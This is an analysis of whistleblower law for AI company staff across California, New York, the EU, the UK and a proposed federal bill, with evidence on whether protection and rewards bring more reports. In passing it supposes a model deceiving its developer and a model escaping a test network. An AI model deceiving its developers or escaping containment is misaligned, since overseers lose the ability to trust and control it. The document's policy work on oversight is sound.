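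In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) also objects that employees would need more than a good-faith belief in the danger. This criticism is weaker because employees don't have to prove that the danger exists. They need "reasonable cause to believe" that it does, which is a common standard in whistleblower law.

The engineer could also use section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which lets any employee report a legal violation to a government agency, whether or not they are a covered employee. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. If her company had promised in its framework to run such tests only on an isolated network, Monday's test would violate the law, and she wouldn't need to predict how many people it might hurt. She would have much less to report if the promise were vaguer.

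Even with a clear promise, the company could argue that it had not violated anything by Thursday. Section 1102.5 also protects employees who refuse to take part in activity that would break the law, so refusing to run the test might give her a stronger claim than reporting it. Under federal workplace safety law, by contrast, complaining is usually safer than refusing.

SB 53 also requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Any employee may tell the authorities if the developer doesn't report it. But an attack that injures nobody may not count as a critical safety incident unless the model also deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely.

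### Whom Californians can tell, and what they can recover

Covered employees may report a catastrophic risk to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate it. Luskin notes that it isn't clear whether "Attorney General" means the state or the US Attorney General, or whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. The law doesn't explicitly protect employees who go to a newspaper, even in an emergency.

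None of these outside recipients is well placed to act. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the state Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, and that no federal body has established authority over such risks. The Office of Emergency Services collects companies' incident reports, but it is not a listed recipient for warnings about dangers that break no law. The engineer might therefore reach an official on Thursday who can't judge the test or stop it by Monday.

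SB 53's rules for lawsuits are stronger. The text that FindLaw publishes uses the contributing-factor test, which favours employees. A court can also grant temporary relief if there is reasonable cause to believe the company violated the law, and it must consider whether other employees would be afraid to speak. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. Temporary relief could matter more to the engineer than eventual damages, since Trevor Murray still had no award thirteen years after UBS dismissed him.

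The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for a large developer under SB 53, takes in that much in less than eleven minutes. Violating the law's other rules can cost up to $1 million. An employee's lawsuit is therefore likely to be the main deterrent, but Luskin warns that SB 53 doesn't specify back pay or damages, so the parties may spend years arguing over what the employee can recover. She thinks an older California claim, for dismissals that violate public policy, may serve many AI employees better.

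Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that some of these limits came from late amendments, which narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

### Which companies SB 53 now covers

According to the Institute for Law & AI, the only publicly known frontier developers under SB 53 on 26 January 2026 were xAI and OpenAI, and only OpenAI counted as a large frontier developer. The list is almost certainly longer now. The threshold of 10^26 computing operations includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company can cross it without starting a larger pretraining run. Companies rarely publish their totals, so outsiders have to estimate them.

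Anthropic has published a compliance framework for SB 53, which suggests that it expects the law to apply to it. xAI very probably counts as a large developer too, because the revenue test includes affiliated companies and xAI is now part of SpaceX. Google and Meta easily pass the revenue test and have very probably passed the computing test. Staff at smaller companies can't assume that SB 53 protects them, but its ban on retaliation applies to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. Only the duty to run an internal channel is limited to large developers.

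### New York's broader rule

New York already protects workers in every industry who report certain dangers, even if the conduct behind them is legal. Since 2022, section 740 of its Labor Law has covered employees who reasonably believe that their employer's conduct breaks the law or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It also covers former employees and individual contractors.

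Employees can report to a supervisor or to a public body, which includes regulators, law enforcement and members of Congress. They must normally make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before reporting to a public body, with exceptions such as when the danger is imminent and serious, or when they reasonably believe that a supervisor already knows and won't fix it. An employee who wins their case can get their job and lost pay back. The court can also add a civil penalty of up to $10,000, and punitive damages if the employer acted maliciously.

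If the engineer worked in her company's New York office, she would have a good claim because she told her manager and the test was only four days away, though the court would have to accept that the break-in would endanger public safety. A colleague in San Francisco who gave the same warning might have no claim.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to disclose their safety measures and promptly report safety incidents, and the state's attorney general can sue violators. Section 740 protects staff who report illegal conduct, so it will then also protect those who report a developer's failure to meet these requirements.

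In September 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through her office's whistleblower portal, where they can remain anonymous. FingerLakes1.com's *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) reports that the appeal applied to any worker with relevant inside knowledge and named no company or investigation.

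People who are invited to report a danger aren't necessarily protected if they do. If the San Francisco engineer used the New York portal to report a test that broke no law, she might have no claim against her employer. SB 53 allows reports to "the Attorney General", which probably doesn't mean New York's, and California's general whistleblower law covers only reports of violations. She could report anonymously, but the company might work out who had noticed the server.

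### The EU directive and the AI Act

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law that they learn of through their work. From 2 August 2026, the AI Act extends this protection to breaches of its own rules. The directive covers employees, contractors, job applicants, former staff and people who work for suppliers, which would probably include many outside evaluators. The Institute for Law & AI notes that it also covers family members, which SB 53 does not. This could matter to couples who both work in AI.

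The directive lets staff report to the authorities without first telling their employer. In November 2025 the European AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, opened an online tool that accepts anonymous reports and lets the office send questions back. The AI Office has technical specialists and can fine a developer, so it is closer to an expert recipient than anyone on California's list. The directive also protects people who go public if earlier reports brought no appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger.

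Once an employee shows that they made a report and then suffered harm at work, the employer must prove that it acted for other good reasons. Staff must rely on the national law that implements the directive, and each member state sets its own penalties and compensation.

The directive's main weakness for the engineer is that it protects reports of breaches, not of dangers in general. It covers breaches that are very likely but haven't happened yet, so she could report on Thursday. But the AI Act excludes much of the research and testing companies do before putting a model on the market. If Monday's test used a model the company already sold in Europe, she could argue that the company was failing in its duty to assess and reduce serious risks. If the model was only for internal research, there might be no breach to report. If she worked in San Francisco under a California contract, she probably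 couldn't bring a European claim.

### The United Kingdom

UK law is closer to New York's. Since 1999 it has protected workers who reasonably believe that they are acting in the public interest and that their information tends to show one of several problems, including a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, or a danger to anyone's health or safety, even if the danger is legal. The problem can be one that is only "likely" to arise, which an appeal tribunal has read as more probable than not. The engineer would still only need to believe that people would probably be put at risk, not that someone would probably be hurt.

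An AI developer's employee in the UK could safely report a danger to her employer, but she would have more difficulty reporting it outside the company. The government keeps a list of bodies that can receive reports, but most are regulators of particular fields, and the UK has no regulator for frontier AI models. She would have to meet much stricter conditions to go to the press. If she is dismissed for reporting, an employment tribunal can award uncapped compensation. It can also order her employer to keep paying her until the hearing if she applies within seven days of her dismissal.

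### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

In May 2025 U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which would close much of the gap in federal law. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, regardless of the company's revenue or computing power. They could report to a regulator, law enforcement, the Attorney General, any member of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with the authority to deal with the problem.

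The bill covers AI-related breaches of federal law and security lapses that might let someone steal state-of-the-art AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo warning that spies could steal OpenAI's secrets would probably have qualified. The bill also covers "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

The phrase "failure to appropriately respond" could cause trouble for the engineer. When she first speaks to her manager on Thursday, the company has not yet had a chance to respond, so it could argue that her warning described a danger but not a failure, and that the bill therefore didn't protect it. If the manager promises to look at the server over the weekend, she also has to decide whether that is an appropriate response before she calls a regulator.

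Gitau and colleagues want to remove these words. They argue that an employee would have to prove both that there was a danger and that the company responded inadequately, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however superficial. They may overstate the burden, because the bill protects employees who "reasonably believe" there was a failure, even if they are wrong. But their basic objection is sound, since a law meant to encourage early warnings should clearly protect the first one. Employers could reply that the words give them a fair chance to fix a problem before an employee reports it outside the company. New York handles this better by requiring employees to try to tell their employer first, with listed exceptions.

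An employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department did not reach a final decision within 180 days, the employee could normally sue in federal court and have a jury trial. An employee who won would get their job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. Companies couldn't use an arbitration clause to keep the case out of court.

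The bill doesn't mention equity, so double back pay may not include it. Suppose the engineer earned $400,000 a year in salary and $600,000 a year in shares, and won her case two years after her dismissal. Double back pay would be $1.6 million before interest if only her salary counted, and $4 million if her shares counted too. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to include equity explicitly.

They also want the bill to cover people who have access to a model under a written agreement, such as METR's staff. As drafted, it defines an employer as someone who pays the worker. Evaluators paid by their own organisation would therefore have no protection against the developer, which could respond to an unwelcome report by cutting off their access.

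The bill is also weak on confidentiality agreements. It would stop a company from enforcing one against a whistleblower who had made a protected disclosure, but it wouldn't clearly stop the company from writing one. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress. The office found that broad agreements discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know they can't be enforced. The Securities and Exchange Commission treats imposing such an agreement as a violation in itself, and one of its cases in fiscal year 2024 led to an $18 million penalty. SB 53 is stronger than the federal bill here because it forbids frontier developers from even adopting a contract that prevents covered employees from making protected reports.

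The bill has no civil fine for retaliation. Gitau and colleagues propose a fine of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue per violation. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $50 million, or 5,000 times the penalty in California. They also propose presuming that any punishment within 90 days of a protected report is retaliation, unless the company proves otherwise. This presumption would help an employee who makes one report in ten years, but it would always apply to a safety researcher who makes one every two months.

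Both critiques come largely from the same people. Sayidali and the article's two other authors also worked on the longer analysis, and one of the three runs the AI Whistleblower Initiative. They want Congress to pass the bill.

Small changes to the engineer's case would lead to different results:

| Law | She is an independent contractor | The model would steal data but hurt nobody | She tells a newspaper |
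|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No protection | Protection only if the damage could exceed $1 billion or the test breaks the law | No explicit protection |
| New York's section 740 | Protection | Doubtful, unless the test breaks the law | No protection |
| EU directive | Protection | Protection if the test breaches EU law | Protection if earlier reports failed or the danger is imminent |
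| UK law | Often protection | Doubtful, unless a crime or legal breach is likely | Protection only under strict conditions |
| Federal bill, if enacted | Protection | Doubtful, unless national security is at stake or the test breaks federal law | No protection |

### Where the federal proposals stand

The bill has made little progress on its own. LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, a page that tracks the bill, records that the Senate sent it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions the day it was introduced. Only one of the bill's six cosponsors was among the committee's 23 members.

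In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so this was the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another.

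The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is a later text, dated 8 December. It has nine divisions, including one for intelligence and one for "Other Matters", but whether it contains the whistleblower amendment is unconfirmed. The text was still a bill at that date, so AI staff could not yet rely on the amendment even if it was included. If the final law omits the amendment, S. 1792 will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

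The Great American AI Act, a broad bipartisan draft from the House, contains its own whistleblower protections but may also remove existing ones. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, describes a June 2026 House proposal, apparently the same draft, that would allow the federal government to override state AI laws for three years. Whistleblower groups had opposed that idea in a December 2025 letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), arguing that it would remove safety standards as well as protections for staff. If Congress overrode SB 53, for example, Californians could lose both its ban on retaliation and the rules whose violation they can now report. A general employment law such as New York's section 740 might survive, depending on the wording.

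In July, members of the House introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). After the Hugging Face attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed for a committee to take up the bill in September and add language on containing AI models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). A containment rule could help the engineer even if it didn't mention whistleblowers. If federal law required companies to isolate such tests, she could report Monday's test as a violation without having to argue how dangerous it was.

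### Vague standards, leaked secrets and meritless claims

Employers have some good reasons to be wary of these laws. A manager may not know whether an engineer's 2% chance of disaster is a "substantial" danger, and the company could be sued if the manager guesses wrong. California's numerical threshold is also hard to apply, because nobody can work out in advance whether an escaped model would do $900 million of damage or $1.1 billion. It is harder on employees than the federal wording, since they have to make that estimate before speaking. Courts have at least been interpreting the federal phrase for decades, although few of their decisions concern anything like an AI test. A regulator could clarify the phrase by publishing examples, such as a test network with an unguarded connection to the internet.

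Companies also worry about their secrets. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* argues that Grassley's bill protects more people and more kinds of disclosure than SB 53 while still safeguarding employers' legitimate interests. For example, the bill protects reports to officials and managers but not to the press or a rival company. But those officials include all 535 members of Congress, so an engineer could send any of them complete instructions for defeating a model's safeguards. Few congressional offices have staff who could judge the instructions or a secure place to keep them. Naming one agency with technical experts to receive these reports would reduce the risk of leaks and make it more likely that someone understood the warning.

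Employees who report dangers may also be liable for revealing trade secrets. A 2016 federal law protects people from liability for revealing a trade secret in confidence to the government, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer who reveals one to report a danger that breaks no law may not qualify. Grassley's bill protects only "lawful" acts, so a company might argue that revealing the secret was unlawful and that the bill doesn't protect her either. Congress could prevent this by extending the 2016 law to reports of substantial and specific dangers.

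The remaining worry is that an employee who expects to be fired will invent a concern. None of these laws protects an employee who doesn't believe their own report, but a company may have to spend a lot to prove that the employee didn't believe it. Grassley's bill borrows its complaint procedure from the airline whistleblower law, which lets the Department of Labor dismiss weak complaints early and make an employee pay up to $1,000 of the employer's legal fees for a frivolous one. That is too little to deter a well-paid engineer. A New York court can make the employee pay the employer's reasonable legal fees if the claim had no basis in law or fact.

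A rule that made every losing employee pay the company's legal bill would go too far. Suppose an honest employee has a 70% chance of winning and the company's bill is $2 million. The employee would face an expected cost of $600,000, and many people in that position would give up. Under New York's rule, an employee who had a reasonable case and lost doesn't have to pay.

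## Whether protection and rewards bring more reports

Whistleblower laws are based on the assumption that people will report more dangers if they are better protected from retaliation. Some governments also pay for reports. Researchers have tested both approaches, but mostly on fraud and workplace injuries, because there have been too few AI whistleblowers to study statistically.

### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

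In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) examined what moves people to report, to help a government design a whistleblower office for AI. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists, one kept by the Government Accountability Project, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers, and one on Wikipedia. The cases span 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries. Each took 90 minutes to three hours to research, mainly from interviews and press reports.

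Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, a range that allows for cases where the sources didn't settle the question. At least 13% received death threats. Half made their first report inside the organisation, but at least 83% made their last one outside it. Four people, or 13%, sought anonymity, and two of them were later identified.

Of the 30 whistleblowers, at least 87% had a moral motive, at least a third had a grudge, and only 27% had a financial motive. The last figure may understate how much money matters, because just four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them.

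The people on the lists became famous, usually because their reports succeeded. People who reported anonymously or were ignored are unlikely to appear, so the 13% is probably much too low for whistleblowers in general. The retaliation figure could be too high, because a dismissal makes a better news story, or too low, because people whom retaliation silenced early never became well known. Even without these biases, 17 cases out of 30 would be compatible with a true rate from about 39% to 73%.

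The study also has no comparison group. At least 43% of these people worried about retaliation, yet all of them reported. To learn whether protection or money changes anyone's decision, researchers need to compare people who had it with people who didn't.

### Healthcare fraud and the False Claims Act

The False Claims Act, a US law from the Civil War, lets a private person sue a company that has defrauded the federal government. If the suit succeeds, that person keeps 15% to 30% of the money recovered. The government pays for much of American healthcare, so an employee who discovers fraud at a healthcare company has a better chance of a reward than one who discovers it at, say, a clothing company.

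*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%). They exposed 41% in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries. The gap remained when the researchers allowed for how heavily regulated and how hierarchical each industry was. Healthcare may still differ in ways they couldn't measure, such as how strongly staff feel about harm to patients.

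*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) avoids this problem by comparing courts instead of industries. Three appeals-court decisions, in 1994, 2002 and 2007, increased what whistleblowers could expect to win in some parts of the country but not others. Courts in the affected areas then received 6.9% more whistleblower lawsuits relative to courts elsewhere. The effect is modest, but it comes from increasing an existing reward. Introducing a reward where there was none might have a larger effect.

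The same study estimated what whistleblowers gain and lose. A lawsuit had an 18.5% chance of a settlement, the average settlement was $3.8 million, and the whistleblower's share was about 20%, so the expected reward was roughly $140,000. Rewards took about four years to arrive. Whistleblowers' incomes were up to 8.6% lower afterwards than those of similar colleagues, or about $6,500 a year. The researchers inferred these incomes from the neighbourhoods where the whistleblowers lived.

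For most of these employees, the expected reward would cover the loss for two decades. For an AI researcher who earned $1 million a year and lost the same 8.6%, it would cover about 20 months. The expected reward is an average that includes the more than four in five people who sue and get nothing.

### The SEC's reward programme

Since 2011 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has paid whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects because of their information, if the sanctions exceed $1 million. If the SEC collects a $20 million penalty because of a tip, the whistleblower receives between $2 million and $6 million.

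Such a programme can work without producing more reports, because managers who fear a tip may decide not to commit fraud. This deterrence is hard to measure, since the programme began for all US public companies at once. In *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, Berger and Lee (2022) used a comparison group of companies whose investors included the pension funds of states that already had their own reward laws. Those laws could apply if a company defrauded the fund, so the federal programme changed less for these companies. The likelihood of accounting fraud fell by 12% to 22% at the other companies, relative to this group.

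The researchers could not count undiscovered frauds, so, as Berger and Lee explain, they used a score that estimates from a company's accounts how likely they are to have been manipulated. *Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) presents a study by Wiedman and Zhu that also found a deterrent effect.

### Protection without a reward

Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the protections Sarbanes-Oxley introduced in 2002 made employees more likely to expose fraud. The share of frauds exposed by employees fell from 18% to 13%. This is weak evidence against protection because the data end in 2004 and the share exposed by auditors rose from 6% to 24% over the same period, which would have reduced employees' share even if just as many had come forward.

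The evidence from workplace safety is better. US employers can generally dismiss people for any reason, but from the 1970s courts in one state after another forbade them to fire workers for claiming injury compensation or blowing the whistle. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2022) compared states that had adopted this rule with states that had not yet adopted it, and found that the rule cut injuries by 11% to 13%. Some of the reduction may have come from compensation claims rather than whistleblowing.

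Protections that state legislatures passed had a less consistent effect than the court-made rule, under which a worker could win punitive damages. The statutes clearly reduced injuries only where employers faced large penalties. If AI companies respond the same way, SB 53's $10,000 maximum penalty for retaliation will achieve little.

Publicity can also bring in reports at little cost. OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, issues a press release when its penalty for a safety violation exceeds a set amount. *The Effects of Regulators’ Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) compared places where a penalty was just large enough for a press release with places where it fell short. After a release, tips about nearby workplaces in the same industry rose by about 15%. OSHA then carried out more inspections and found more violations, and injuries fell over the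 next two years.

The increase in tips faded after about six months. It occurred mainly when the release mentioned OSHA's whistleblower programme, when the news media covered it, and in states with strong unions. Workers apparently need to know that a channel exists and that somebody acts on the tips, but publicity does less for workers with nobody to protect them. New York's appeal to AI workers in September 2026 told them about a channel, but the state couldn't yet point to a company it had penalised because of a tip.

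### Companies that receive more internal reports

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 US public companies and found that companies with more reports had fewer major lawsuits and paid smaller government fines. This is the opposite of what a manager might expect if they worry that encouraging reports will only create a record for future lawsuits.

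According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), the researchers' summary of an earlier version of the study, a company that used its internal reporting system one standard deviation more than another (a typical gap between companies) had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements. It did not have more reports to regulators.

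The reports may have let managers fix problems early, but well-run companies may also attract more reports and fewer lawsuits. The companies that used their systems most were more profitable and tended to have stronger corporate governance. The study still gives managers good reason not to treat a rising number of reports as bad news.

### Why a share of the fine fits AI poorly

If a reward depends on a fine, the whistleblower gets nothing when no fine is imposed. The San Francisco engineer who warns on Thursday about Monday's test may be reporting something legal. Even if the test would break the law, her warning may persuade the company to cancel it, leaving no violation to punish.

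Where AI laws do provide for fines, the amounts may be too small. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, so the fine for a single violation would fall just short of the SEC's threshold for a reward. Without that threshold, the engineer would get between $100,000 and $300,000 from the maximum fine, which is less than four months' pay if she earned $1 million a year in salary and shares.

Beri and Baker suggest that AI whistleblowers should get at least as high a percentage of the fine as the SEC gives, because AI companies can gain so much by breaking the rules and their staff have lucrative careers to lose. The reward must stay below the fine, or a company and an employee could arrange a violation and split the profit. They add that fines must exceed what a company gains from the violation. Their proposal could work well once lawmakers have banned the dangerous conduct and set large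 fines for it, but it doesn't help with dangerous conduct that is still legal.

A reward set as a percentage of the fine can also encourage people to wait, since the fine is likely to be larger after something has gone wrong. In an experiment by Scheetz and Wall, knowing about the SEC's reward law seemed to make participants more inclined to delay reporting a fraud. They were describing what they would do in an imaginary case, and some were confused about how the SEC calculates its awards. But even a short delay could be serious in AI, where the engineer has four days.

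### Fixed awards and compensation for lost shares

A government could instead pay a fixed award, say $500,000, for a warning that proves useful. A panel of technical experts would decide whether the warning was reasonable and important, given what the employee knew at the time. The employee could receive the award even if no one had broken the law, and would gain nothing by waiting for the damage to grow.

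Another approach is to compensate people for what they lose by reporting. For many AI staff, the largest loss is their unvested shares. A public fund could pay them for most of those shares at the price in the company's latest share sale, then try to recover the money from the company.

Suppose the engineer has $1.2 million in unvested shares and thinks there is a 40% chance that the company will fire her for reporting. Her expected loss is $480,000. A fund that replaced 80% of the shares would reduce this to $96,000. If the panel granted a $500,000 award to one report in ten, the award would be worth only $50,000 to her on average. The three approaches would pay her as follows, assuming that any fine is $10 million:

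| What happens | 10–30% of the fine | Fixed award | Compensation for shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| She warns about a legal test and keeps her job | Nothing | $500,000 if the panel approves | Nothing |
| She warns about a legal test and is fired for it | Nothing | $500,000 if the panel approves | $960,000 |
| She waits, the test breaks the law, and she then reports it and keeps her job | $1 million to $3 million | Probably nothing | Nothing |

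The closest evidence on compensation comes from unemployment benefits, which replace some of the income people lose with a job. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that when benefits rose substantially, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator, which led to more recorded violations and penalties. The effect was concentrated in companies where retaliation was more likely, which suggests that the benefits encouraged complaints by reducing what employees stood to lose.

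Someone who already plans to leave could exploit the compensation by filing a weak report, resigning and claiming the value of their shares. The fund could pay only people the company had punished for reporting, but they would then have to prove why the company dismissed them, which can take years. The fund could partly solve this by paying a few months' salary immediately and the rest once an investigator had confirmed the reason.

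### False reports, mixed motives and bypassed channels

Two studies offer some evidence against critics' concern that rewards attract baseless claims. Dyck and colleagues found that lawsuits that were dismissed or settled for under $3 million were less common in healthcare than elsewhere. But shareholders brought those lawsuits, so they are only indirect evidence of whether employees had made false claims. Dey and colleagues provide more direct evidence. When rewards grew, the government spent 36.5% longer investigating the average case, and the share of cases that settled rose by 3%. Both figures should have fallen if the extra cases had been mostly baseless.

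Filing a lawsuit takes time and requires legal fees, however, while anyone can send a tip. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in fiscal year 2024 and gave awards to 47 people. Many of the other tips may have been honest, and some may lead to awards later, but the SEC had to read them all. Beri and Baker cite an estimate that it has only 30 to 50 staff for this. They argue that false reports do little harm as long as they rarely lead to penalties.

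More reports help an office find more dangers only if it can keep up with them. Suppose an AI office receives 10 correct warnings and 100 mistaken ones a year, and can investigate 50. If it can't tell which are promising, it will find four or five real dangers. Now suppose a reward brings in 15 correct warnings and 300 mistaken ones. With the same staff, the office will find only two or three. If it could investigate every report, it would find all 15, so a government should hire the investigators before it advertises the reward.

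A second objection is that money might drive out moral motives. Beri and Baker report that experiments on this question have had conflicting results. They also cite *Whistle-Blowers’ Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, a 2010 study of 26 people, many of whom stood to collect large rewards. These whistleblowers most often gave integrity, justice and altruism as their reasons. But people may describe their own motives generously, and a study of those who sued can't include anyone the money deterred.

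In AI, a reward could damage a whistleblower's credibility more than their motives. People took Jacob Coxon's warning about Anthropic more seriously because he had given up shares to make it. A company could easily dismiss the same warning from someone who stood to gain $3 million. Compensation avoids most of this problem, because it leaves the whistleblower no richer than if they had kept quiet.

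Employers also fear that rewards will tempt staff to skip internal channels. Akin Gump's *Preventing Government Overpayments to Qui Tam Plaintiffs* argues that the False Claims Act undermines companies' compliance programmes, and proposes capping awards at 10% for people who sue without first reporting internally. But Dey and colleagues found that larger rewards did not reduce the share of employees who had told their company first. Their data don't include problems that companies resolved without a lawsuit, so the study can't rule out that some such problems now go straight to the government.

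For AI, a rule like Akin Gump's would need an exception for emergencies. An engineer who has only four days to act shouldn't lose most of her award for calling a regulator before the company's hotline replied.

### When a sincere expert is wrong

An investigator can check a tip about fraud by looking for evidence such as a false invoice. Warnings about AI models are harder to check because they are often predictions. An honest, highly qualified person can make a wrong prediction, and it may never become clear whether it was wrong.

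Suppose ten evaluators each warn that a different model has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and all ten are right about the odds. If the companies release the models anyway, about nine will probably cause no disaster, and the accurate warnings about them will look like false alarms. There is a 35% chance that none of the ten causes a disaster. If the evaluators had exaggerated and the real risk was 1% for each model, that chance would be 90%. Ten releases without a disaster would therefore do little to show whether the evaluators had been right or had exaggerated.

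Some of the findings on fraud are hard to apply to predictions of danger. Settlements are a reasonable, if imperfect, sign that a fraud claim had merit, but there is no equivalent for predictions. The deterrent effect may also be weaker, because managers broadly know what accounting fraud is and can avoid it, whereas a company can't easily avoid a danger that its own experts disagree about.

Rewards could also influence experts who would never lie. An evaluator with an ambiguous test result might lean towards the more alarming reading if it could earn her $500,000. But she may already lean towards the less alarming one if most of her wealth is in the company's shares.

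The studies of workplace safety are a closer match to AI development, because workers often report a hazard before it has hurt anyone. But an OSHA inspector can check a missing guard rail against a written rule, and workplace injuries are common enough for researchers to detect an 11% fall, which they could not do for AI catastrophes.

The findings on fraud should carry over best to reports about AI that an investigator can check, such as a report of a skipped safety test or a false statement to a regulator. A government could offer rewards for those reports, but only protection and compensation to people who report a prediction. An evaluator who thought a model was too dangerous to release could then say so without losing much, and would have no reward to gain by exaggerating the danger.
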